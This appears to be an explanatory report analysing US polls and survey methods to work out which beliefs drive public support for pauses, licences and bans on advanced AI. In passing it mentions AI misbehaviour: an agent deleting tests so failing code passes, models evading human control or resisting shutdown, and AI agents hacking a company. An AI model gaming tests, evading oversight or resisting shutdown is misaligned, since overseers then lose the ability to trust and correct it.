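# Which beliefs drive support for strict AI regulation

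## The beliefs in question and what it means for one to drive support

Many polls find that most people want strict rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the highly capable systems that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. Majority support alone does not show which beliefs about AI lead people to want the rules. Some supporters may expect humans to lose control of AI. Others may think AI can be controlled but distrust the companies, and many may have thought about neither issue and simply dislike chatbots. The reasons behind the support affect how firm it is. A slowdown in AI progress could erode support that rests on expecting very capable AI within a few years, but it would probably have little effect on support that rests on distrust of companies.

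*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of a national German survey from 2023, lists age, education, ideology and trust in institutions among the known predictors of beliefs about AI (traits or survey answers that go along with an opinion, whether or not they cause it). How people combine these into a view on regulation is much less clear. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found broad support for regulating AI, along with low to middling trust in technology companies to govern themselves. Trust in governments was often not high either, so the public seems to want rules from institutions it doubts.

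### What counts as strict regulation

Strict regulation means binding limits on building or releasing advanced AI. It takes the form of a pause, a licence or a ban.

A pause stops developers from building more capable systems for a set time or until some condition is met. A 2023 open letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes in a draft bill, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If that could not happen quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

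Under licensing, a developer needs approval before releasing a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a bill from US Senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime. The United States already has something close to this in practice. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview in 2026 at the government's request and delayed the broad launch until the Trump administration agreed.

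A ban forbids a whole class of systems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also contains the other two forms. It would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has set rules, and advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, as Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) reports. A pollster who asks only about such a bill as a whole cannot tell which part a supporter likes.

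Support for "some regulation" is a much weaker position than support for strict regulation. The news site Common Dreams contrasts the Sanders–Casar bill with the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards body would publish voluntary guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A respondent who agrees that government should regulate AI could be satisfied with those guidelines. Some proposals fall in between. The FRONTIER Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would set no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models.

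Researchers also differ on what counts as strict regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. They classed bans as "stronger" regulation and slowing development as "softer", meaning measures without direct enforcement. But one of their softer items concerned "government regulation that slows down AI development", which a respondent could easily read as a compulsory pause.

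### The four beliefs

Timeline scepticism is the belief that very capable AI is far off or will never come. It should lower support for strict regulation, because limits on something decades away can wait, but a sceptic may still favour regulation. Someone who thinks such a machine will never exist gives up nothing by ticking "support" for a ban on it, and a sceptic may want licences because of what today's systems do. Someone who expects very capable AI soon may also oppose a pause, for fear that a rival country will build it first.

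Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. For example, an AI agent told to make a failing program pass its tests might delete the tests instead of fixing the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers find misalignment hard to prevent partly because the mathematical objectives they use in training often capture only part of what they want. A model may learn to predict the next word when the real aim is an accurate and helpful product. The deleted tests are a minor case. The most extreme case, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* from CSIS, a Washington security think tank, is a model with a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. CSIS adds that studies have shown models taking harmful actions but have not demonstrated such objectives in models on the market.

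Misalignment scepticism is the belief that even very capable AI will stay under human control. It should lower support for strict regulation, most of all for a ban on superintelligence, because the main argument for a ban is that humans could lose control. Fortune, for example, quotes Sanders asking whether people want a machine that "could act independently of human control". But a person who holds this belief can still worry about who will control the AI.

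Surveys often measure what researchers call perceived risk, which is how harmful a respondent thinks AI is or will be. This is broader than either belief. Bullock and colleagues averaged agreement with four statements, one that AI is likely to cause human extinction and one each that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. Someone worried about jobs or surveillance could agree with the last three without ever having considered misalignment. A link between perceived risk and support is therefore only indirect evidence about misalignment scepticism.

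Distrust of companies is doubt that AI developers will put safety before profit, or that they can control what they build. Either doubt should raise support for strict regulation, and a person can hold one without the other, since a well-meaning company may still be unable to control its AI. Bullock and colleagues asked about both doubts and about trust in companies generally, then averaged the answers. Their question on competence, whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions, overlaps with misalignment, because someone who answers "no" may have a low opinion of the company or may believe that nobody could do it.

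Distrust of regulators is doubt that government is able or willing to regulate AI well. Its expected effect on support depends on the policy. Under licensing, officials judge whether a model is safe, so a person who thinks they are incompetent or too close to the industry has a reason to oppose it. A ban seems to rely less on officials' judgment, so the same person might support it as strongly as anyone else, or prefer it for that reason. Bullock and colleagues instead predicted that trust in government would increase support for both bans and slowdowns.

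Responses may depend heavily on whether people think about enforcement. Under the ban that Sanders and Casar propose, a cabinet-level agency would monitor advanced systems throughout their life, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found. A respondent who thinks of those duties has as much reason to worry about the regulator under this ban as under a licence, but few people are likely to think of them when answering a one-line poll question about a ban.

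### Three meanings of "drive"

Market researchers have long used the term "key driver analysis" for ranking the survey answers associated with an outcome (Grömping, 2015, *Variable importance in regression models*). Saying that a belief drives support for strict regulation can mean that it explains why average support is high, that it explains why some people support strict rules more than others, or that changing it would change someone's mind. People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true of a belief when another is not.

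Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of people hold belief A, and that 65% of them support strict regulation, compared with 55% of everyone else. Overall support is then 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 55, or 64%. For belief B, suppose that only half of people hold it, and that 80% of them support strict regulation, compared with 45% of everyone else. Overall support is then nearly the same, at 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 45, or 62.5%. If each belief causes the difference in support between those who hold it and those who don't, support would fall by 9 points, to 55%, if everyone stopped holding A. It would fall by 17.5 points, to 45%, if everyone stopped holding B, even though far fewer people held B than A.

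A third belief, C, completes the picture. Nearly everyone holds it, and the few who do not are strongly against strict rules.

| Belief | Share who hold it | Support among holders | Support among the rest | Overall support | Support if nobody held it | Correlation with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 65% | 55% | 64% | 55% | 0.06 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 45% | 62.5% | 45% | 0.36 |
| C | 98% | 65% | 15% | 64% | 15% | 0.15 |

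The political scientist Christopher Achen gave each of the three meanings its own measure, and Grömping presents them side by side. For the average, the measure is "level importance", the effect of a belief multiplied by its mean, which for a yes-or-no belief is the share of people who hold it. That gives 10 × 0.9 = 9 points for A, 17.5 for B and 49 for C, the same as the falls in the table, so C contributes the most to average support. For differences between people, the measure is "dispersion importance", which for a single belief is the same as the correlation in the last column. B scores far higher than the others on this measure because a belief that almost everyone shares cannot explain much about how people differ. For changing a mind, the measure is "theoretical importance", the effect of the belief on a person who gains or loses it. Gaining or losing A changes a person's chance of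 support by 10 points, B by 35 and C by 50.

A campaigner for regulation would also need to know what share of people don't yet hold each belief. Persuading everyone of A would add one point to overall support, as would persuading everyone of C, while persuading everyone of B would add 17.5 points. An opponent of regulation would look instead at how far support falls when people lose each belief, and would try to weaken belief in C.

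Achen thought researchers seldom wanted to know dispersion importance and criticised how routinely they reported it. Grömping goes further and finds no convincing theoretical basis for any importance measure now in use, which leaves these measures as rough guides when researchers lack a good theory of the subject.

All these calculations assume that the belief causes the support. But people who already dislike AI or want the companies stopped may adopt beliefs that justify their position, such as that AI products are dangerous. Or a third factor, such as a general suspicion of big business, may cause both the belief and the support. In either case, the 35-point gap for belief B could be real, but persuading everyone to abandon B would leave support at 62.5%.

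### What each kind of evidence can establish

A crosstab is a table that splits poll answers by group or by the answer to another question. It shows how common a belief is and how much support differs between people who hold it and people who do not. That is enough to fill in the first five columns of the table above, but not the sixth, because reverse causation and common causes produce the same pattern as a belief that drives support. Small groups also make the estimates imprecise. In a poll of 1,000 people, 100 would reject belief A, and the margin of error on their support would be about ten points either way, as large as the gap the crosstab is meant to reveal. Only 20 would reject C. The beliefs that matter most to average support can be the hardest to study this way because so few people lack them.

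Regression compares people who differ on one answer while holding their other answers fixed. It can show whether distrust of companies still goes along with support for a ban among people of the same age, politics and perceived risk. This removes only the common causes that the pollster measured. It cannot rule out reverse causation when each person answers every question on the same day, and Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causal relationships with their data. Holding answers fixed can also hide an effect. If distrust of companies makes people think AI is more dangerous, and that makes them want a ban, then comparing only people who see equal danger leaves out that part of distrust's effect. Results are usually reported as standardised coefficients (the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with a one standard deviation change in the predictor), which depend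 on how divided the public is as well as on how much the belief matters.

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents different texts or questions, so differences in their answers can be attributed to what they saw. Random assignment also rules out reverse causation. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a methods guide from EGAP, notes that the result describes the group's average, not any single person. The guide also covers conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between options whose features vary at random. In AI policy, these can show whether people prefer a ban to a licence, or one enforcer to another, but the beliefs behind those preferences have to be inferred.

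Showing that a text changed support is not enough to show that the belief it targeted did. The text may fail to change that belief, in which case unchanged support doesn't show whether the belief matters. Researchers therefore use a manipulation check, a question that tests whether the text changed the intended belief. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) gives advice on measuring such changes and on "demand effects", where respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. The text may also change other beliefs. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that calling an imaginary country "a democracy" also changes where people think it is. Similarly, a paragraph forecasting superintelligence within five years might also make AI seem more dangerous and its makers more reckless, and a rise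 in support could then come from any of these three beliefs.

The effects are usually modest as well. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, found across 20 survey experiments that people move slightly towards the information they receive, whatever they believed before. A weak effect from one paragraph of text does not rule out a strong effect from a year of alarming news, and a clear effect in an experiment does not guarantee a strong one outside it. Barabas and colleagues compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with two real government announcements on the same topics. Information changed attitudes in the experiments, but the announcements had no discernible effect except among people who came across the facts in the media. Even among those people, the effects were smaller than in the experiments and sometimes went the opposite way.

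A message test ranks arguments by how convincing or motivating an audience finds them. It works well enough for campaigners choosing their words, but it is weak evidence about causes. People tend to give high ratings to arguments for what they already think, and they may rate an argument as convincing without being moved by it. Unless some respondents see no message, the test has no baseline for measuring change. The ranking also covers only the arguments the sponsor chose to include. In the made-up example, a message based on belief A would very likely score higher than one based on belief B because 90% of the audience already agree with A, even though B has three and a half times as much effect on a person's support.

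## What polls show about support, by wording and by group

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said too fast, 8% said too slow, and about a quarter said the pace was right. In February, 63% said too fast in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), even though Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. An Economist/YouGov poll in May put the figure at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

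Unease about the pace of AI development is only loosely connected to support for strict regulation. In the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a Minnesota truck driver said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A person can worry about this without having any view on licences or bans.

### Support for pauses, approval and bans

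Binding safety standards attract the broadest support. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 2026. Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. This is a mild form of strict regulation, since a company could meet the standards without stopping work or seeking permission.

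Support for a pause was much lower in the same poll. Quinnipiac offered four courses that US AI companies could take. 30% of respondents chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) added the two together and reported that nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping, but most of those people had chosen slowing down over a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, 2026, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

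The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US nonprofit, asked the most detailed questions about approval before release. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026, through opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys online, and gives a margin of error of 4.2 points. In its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 65% preferred requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. Respondents also preferred a formal review process, which AIPI likened to the one for new drugs, over "light-touch oversight" by 68% to 20%. AIPI did not specify in any of these questions what would happen to a model that failed, so some supporters may have had a licence in mind and others an inspection that could not block a release.

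Few pollsters ask about a permanent ban. Bryson Gillette did in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, published by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The survey described "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Asked how such AI should be developed, 30% said never. Roughly another third would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.

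### Why "support for a ban" can mean 63% or 21%

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) also described three policies and had voters choose between them two at a time. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording, which matters a good deal here.

Under "no regulation", developers would face no new requirements and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety measures and security standards into their most advanced models, including measures to stop the AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. Under the "ban", building systems more powerful than today's "would be made illegal for the time being", until research had proved them safe. AIPI calls this a ban, but it is a pause because it would end once that condition was met.

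Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Support for the ban was therefore 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered.

In the two pairings, 63% of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over standards. Anyone whose favourite policy is the ban would choose it both times, so at most 21% of voters like it best. At least 42 of the 63 points, or two-thirds of the ban's apparent support, must therefore come from people who chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. Their support was for some regulation rather than for a ban in particular. AIPI similarly reads the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

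The standards option promised guardrails against AI evading human control, so the choice between it and a ban depends partly on whether people believe the guardrails would work. A voter who fears misalignment but expects them to work has no reason to prefer a ban, while a voter who thinks nobody knows how to build them has a strong one. AIPI did not ask about this belief, so the 21% figure should not be read as the share of people who think AI is too dangerous to build.

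Other questions about halting AI development until it is safe fill in the range:

| What respondents could choose | Pollster | Support for halting |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: no AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |
| Support or oppose: an immediate pause until safety is proven | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | just under two-thirds |
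| A temporary ban or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other courses | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| A temporary ban or mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

These proposals differ in strictness, since a halt on AI "smarter than humans" leaves more room for development than a halt on anything more powerful than today's models. But the main pattern is that support drops by half or more once respondents can choose a milder kind of intervention. A pollster who offers a pause on its own, or against doing nothing, will find a majority for it.

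AIPI repeated the exercise with data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Given a choice between a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and no data centre at all, 57% chose to bar it and 21% to allow it. When the data centre came with safety requirements and job protections such as worker retraining, 38% would bar it and 47% would allow it. Opposition to data centres kept two-thirds of its supporters when the alternative was regulated, while the AI ban kept one-third. One likely reason is that AI safety rules do nothing about electricity bills, which Claims Journal lists as a cause of the backlash. When Quinnipiac simply asked people whether they would oppose a new data centre in their community, 72% said yes.

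AIPI states that most of its policy questions presented each option with the strongest objection to it, but the toplines for the three pairings above show only descriptions of the policies. Support was lower where AIPI did include arguments from both sides. After a warning that government testing of models for national security risks could give officials too much influence over private companies, 59% supported such testing and 23% opposed it. A bill requiring companies to run safety tests themselves drew 71% support. The difference could reflect distrust of regulators, but the evidence is weak because the two questions also used different arguments.

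### The pull towards "agree"

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. The 2023 AIMS survey, run by the nonprofit Sentience Institute and analysed by Bullock and colleagues, shows this effect for AI regulation. In it, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said they opposed such regulation when asked the reverse.

The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of the public must be willing to agree with both statements. Excluding them from each figure leaves consistent support at no more than 63% and consistent opposition at no more than 29%. If some people would agree with neither statement, the share who agree with both must be larger, and consistent support and opposition must both be smaller. The gap is 34 points in every case, because people who agree with both statements add equally to both sides. The survey therefore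 shows that supporters of slowing AI outnumber opponents by a wide margin, but 71% overstates how many supporters there are.

The highest figures in AIPI's poll come from questions of this type. Of those polled, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. AIPI did not test the opposite statements, so readers cannot correct these figures as they can those from the AIMS survey.

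Another of its statements said both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Among voters, 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. The 7% may understate the share who are sceptical about misalignment, because someone who thinks the risk is small may still want Congress to deal with it, and respondents could not agree with one claim and reject the other.

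Offering a middle answer lowers measured support for slowing AI. In 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. In an AIPI poll cited in the same article, 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. Many people who call the pace fine apparently choose "slower" when asked which way to change it.

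### Who pays for the questions

Sponsorship does not seem to explain why support is high. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) promised at its founding to "advocate for a cautious approach", with policymakers setting clear rules, and the Future of Life Institute has campaigned for a pause. But Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent standards, higher than the 78% AIPI found for mandatory ones.

A 2025 Gallup poll of Americans got a similar result with a sponsor that has different priorities, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen the United States in technological competition with China. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports that 80% of respondents in the Gallup poll wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more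 slowly.

Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked and which answers make the headline. Public Citizen headlined the Gallup poll with the finding that 97% of Americans want AI safety and security to be subject to rules. But Gallup reported that only 54% said the US government should write rules for the companies, while 53% said companies should work together on a shared set. These figures are compatible, because a respondent who wants rules may be content for the industry to write them. The 97% therefore measures support for some regulation and is weak evidence of support for binding limits.

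In a similar case, a heading in AIPI's report states that every oversight measure tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but the chart beneath it omits several measures that fell short. According to AIPI's own toplines, 62% of Republicans chose required review over voluntary review, 61% chose government-led standards over company-led ones, and 49% supported working with other countries on shared standards. The first two are still comfortable majorities, but the heading makes Republican support look more uniform than it was. The omitted measures give governments a larger role.

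### Safety against falling behind China

Polls find majorities in favor of caution even when they mention competition with China. The most common political objection to a pause is that China would use the time to overtake the United States. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten favored careful development to manage the risks and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. A 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters also found that voters rank safeguards ahead of innovation.

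In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% thought safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% thought the reverse, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). That question did not mention China. When Quinnipiac asked about China separately, 69% said staying ahead was important, but Claims Journal points out that the results don't show how the same people would rank safety against staying ahead of China. AP-NORC also had respondents rate each priority separately, and about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Because a person can rate both highly, these ratings don't show which one people would choose if the two conflicted.

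AIPI's questions contain the same ambiguity. After reading that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors, the voters it polled preferred more safety review to a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly, by 69% to 19%. They also ranked keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage above giving developers freedom to innovate, by 71% to 17%. Many voters, then, want both safety review and a lead over rivals.

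In an older AIPI poll, reported by Time in June 2024, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The cautious option assumed that the United States could stop every country, so voters gave up very little by choosing it.

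Support falls when a question states the drawbacks of regulation more explicitly. AIPI's 2026 question on shared international standards included the objection that China might continue developing AI without restrictions. Overall, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them, while Republicans split 49% to 33%. Overall support was lower than for almost any other safeguard in the poll, although the question also raised the prospect of foreign influence over US companies.

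None of these questions made people choose between a pause and China building the system first. Slower development is a much smaller sacrifice than coming second, especially for people who expect superintelligence soon.

### Knowledge, use and expertise

Bryson Gillette asked respondents what AI can already do and scored their answers. It classed the 24% who got 12 to 16 answers right as having high knowledge, and the 15% who got seven or fewer right as having low knowledge.

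High scorers were much more worried. 77% of them said the possibility of AI systems becoming uncontrollable was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. The figures for human extinction were 79% and 48%. Gaps this large are well beyond sampling error, given about 480 people in the high group and 300 in the low group. High scorers were also more than twice as likely to think it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm if developed without proper safeguards (67% to 30%).

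The link between knowledge scores and fear of losing control of AI does not show that learning about AI causes that fear. Some of the questions asked about alarming abilities, including whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer was that it already can. People who believe this score higher and have more reason to worry about control, so part of the link comes from how knowledge was measured. High scorers were also more worried about nearly everything else. For example, 75% of them and 48% of low scorers said concentration of power in whoever creates the technology was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, a slightly bigger gap than for loss of control.

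The question is a poor measure of scepticism about misalignment. It was about whether loss of control would be a good reason not to build the technology, and someone can answer yes while thinking loss of control very unlikely.

High scorers were the most worried about AI, but among the three knowledge groups, only low scorers had an immediate pause in their top three approaches, ranking it second. High scorers put regulation like that of pharmaceuticals first, which is close to licensing because drug makers need approval before they can sell a product. This suggests that worry about control does not lead directly to support for the strictest policy. High scorers seem to favour a regulator that can refuse approval, and may regard a halt to all development as too blunt.

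The rankings show the order of each group's preferences, not how many people support each option. A pause could rank second among low scorers only because they support the alternatives less, and high scorers could support a pause at the same rate or a higher one and still rank it fourth. Low scorers also seem less consistent. When Bryson Gillette asked about unrestricted development separately, 39% of them supported it, but when they had to choose one position, only 21% to 23%, depending on the type of AI, wanted development through normal business processes or as fast as possible. The tendency to agree with poll statements may explain part of the difference, and could also have raised their support for a pause.

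Other ways of identifying people who know about AI give nearly the opposite result. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 39% among daily users and 52% among people who work in AI or machine learning. But heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among AI workers, so at least half of them supported it and some must have supported both. The figures for AI workers are less certain than the others because any national sample includes few of them.

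These groups overlap surprisingly little with the high scorers, who used AI much as everyone else did and most often described their knowledge of it as "basic". Using AI every day or working on it may make people more relaxed about it. But it is at least as plausible that people who like AI choose to use it, call themselves experts and look for jobs in the industry, or that industry workers don't want to lose their jobs.

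### Age, gender and party

Women are more worried about AI than men are. In AIPI's poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about it. Bryson Gillette found that an immediate pause was among women's top three approaches but not among men's. Two-thirds of the people who wanted superhuman AI developed under normal conditions or faster were men.

The polls conflict on age. AIPI found that the share of voters more concerned than excited about AI rose from 41% among those under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over, the widest demographic gap in its study. Ortutay and Sanders report that AP-NORC found the reverse three months later, with people under 30 expressing more concern than people aged 60 or over. The questions were different, and a young person may be excited about AI and still think it is developing too fast. Opinion may also have shifted, as Gallup (2026) found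 that young adults had become notably more sceptical of AI that year. AP-NORC is the better guide to young Americans as a whole because it drew its sample at random from a panel built to represent all adults, whereas AIPI interviewed likely voters from opt-in panels.

Voters under 35 were the least worried age group in AIPI's poll, and they were also less supportive of strict rules. Only 50% of them preferred required review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. But three-quarters of them wanted the off switch, which they could support without giving anything up.

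Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). AP-NORC found a similar gap when it asked about the pace of AI, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying it was too fast.

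The partisan gap is far narrower on safeguards. In AIPI's poll, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and a formal safety review did slightly better among Republicans. AIPI concludes that partisan differences are negligible and says the widest gap in its study is 11 points, on export controls. However, its topline results show a 17-point gap on the temporary ban, which 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose over no regulation.

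Perceived risk may therefore matter more for a ban than for standards. The parties differ by 24 points in alarm about AI but by only five points in support for standards, a smaller gap than we would expect if alarm were the main source of that support. Republicans who doubt that the risks are very serious seem to want standards anyway, perhaps for national security reasons. This comparison is only suggestive, because it relies on different polls with different samples and the parties differ in much besides their views of AI.

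### Believing in the danger and caring about it

How many people believe that AI could wipe out humanity depends on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. In a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds saw a moderate risk that it could do so. When The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. These figures are compatible, since people can reasonably worry about an unlikely event that would kill everyone. Only The Argument's poll comes close to measuring how many people expect extinction.

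In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. Even if everyone in that 6% thought extinction likely, fewer than a quarter of the voters who expect it would rank AI that high. Taken literally, the two answers are hard to reconcile. Some voters may think that no politician can do anything about extinction, or that it is too far off to affect their vote. Others may have answered "likely" without having thought much about it before. A voter who worries about AI taking jobs might also choose the economy as an issue.

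People who seldom think about AI policy have little reason to hold a fixed view of it, which helps to explain why support for halting AI can range from 21% to 82%. Low salience also means that a majority for strict rules may put little pressure on politicians. The Argument's salience figure may already be out of date, because the poll ended before July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI hacked the company Hugging Face. By October, Claims Journal was calling AI a key issue in the midterm elections. AIPI's finding that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue is weaker evidence of rising salience, because people can predict that others will care without caring themselves.

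### Beliefs that overlap in the same people

The published crosstabs mostly split support by age, party or knowledge, not by beliefs about AI. Arithmetic on Quinnipiac's totals can still rule out some explanations.

Neither concern about human survival nor distrust of AI companies is necessary for supporting independent safety standards. Total support was 86%, while 73% were concerned about human survival. Even if everyone in that 73% supported the standards, the other 13 points must have come from the remaining 27%, so at least about half of that group supported them too. Similarly, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 12 of the 86 points came from the other 26%.

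Fear of losing control does not seem to be the main worry of most supporters either. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans and 33% about AI agents. Even if everyone in that 33% supported the standards, they would make up less than two-fifths of supporters.

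This kind of arithmetic cannot show how much each belief adds to support, because the beliefs overlap. With 73% of respondents concerned about survival and 74% distrustful of company leaders, at least 47% must be both. The overlap is probably larger, in which case a crosstab of support by concern is largely also a crosstab by distrust, and either belief could explain a difference in support. To see how concern affects support without distrust, a pollster would need respondents who are concerned about survival but don't distrust the leaders. They make up at most 26% of the sample, or about 310 people, and probably far fewer.

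Knowledge of AI overlaps with education and age. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 53% of high scorers had a college education and 47% were 55 or older, while 78% of low scorers had no degree. A pause was among the top three approaches for low scorers, and also for people without a degree, households earning under $50,000, and people who had rarely or never used AI. Low scorers' preference for a pause could therefore come from what they know about AI, from their schooling or income, or from having so little use for AI that they would lose nothing if it stopped.

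## Statistical models that compare perceived risk with trust

Many people who worry about AI also distrust the companies that build it, and regression can partly separate the two beliefs. In the surveys that allow this, perceived risk predicts support for slowing or banning AI development better than trust does. Perceived risk predicts support for regulation of any kind much less well.

### Three models of support for slowdowns and bans

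Bullock and colleagues make the most direct comparison, using the AIMS survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with each policy statement from 1 to 7. The researchers measured support for a slowdown by averaging the answers to three statements: one supporting public campaigns to slow AI development, one supporting government regulation that slows it, and one opposing such regulation, whose scores they reversed. They measured support for a ban by averaging answers about banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience (the capacity to have experiences) in AI. Average support was 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for a ban, somewhat above the midpoint of 4.

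Three regressions for each policy added predictors in stages. The baseline model contained age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation and how often people came across AI. It explained 8% of the variance in support for a slowdown and 6% for a ban, so these factors are very weak predictors of a person's view. Adding trust in governments, in companies and in AI products such as chatbots and robots raised the figures to 28% for a slowdown and 20% for a ban. Adding perceived risk raised both to 46%.

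The table shows the standardised coefficients from the last two models, next to the raw correlations, which hold nothing else fixed.

| Predictor | Slowdown: raw correlation | Slowdown: trust model | Slowdown: full model | Ban: raw correlation | Ban: trust model | Ban: full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | not included | 0.49 | 0.64 | not included | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
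| Trust in companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI products | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.39 | −0.16 |

For two people whose answers differ only on perceived risk, the full model predicts that the one who scores a standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) will score almost a full point higher on support for a ban. An equally large difference in trust in government is associated with a difference of only a fifth of a point in support.

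The rise in explained variance from 20% to 46% depends on the order in which the predictors went in. Perceived risk overlaps with trust, and whichever goes in first gets the credit for what they share. Squaring the raw correlations shows that perceived risk on its own would explain 36% of the variance in support for a slowdown and 41% for a ban. The variance then splits into three parts:

| Share of variance in support | Slowdown | Ban |
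|---|---|---|
| Explained only by perceived risk | 18% | 26% |
| Explained only by trust and personal traits | 10% | 5% |
| Explained by either | 18% | 15% |
| Unexplained | 54% | 54% |

For bans, perceived risk explains more than trust and personal traits however the shared part is divided, since 26% is more than 5% and 15% combined. The result is less clear for slowdowns. If all of the shared part were attributed to trust and personal traits, they would explain 28% and perceived risk only 18%.

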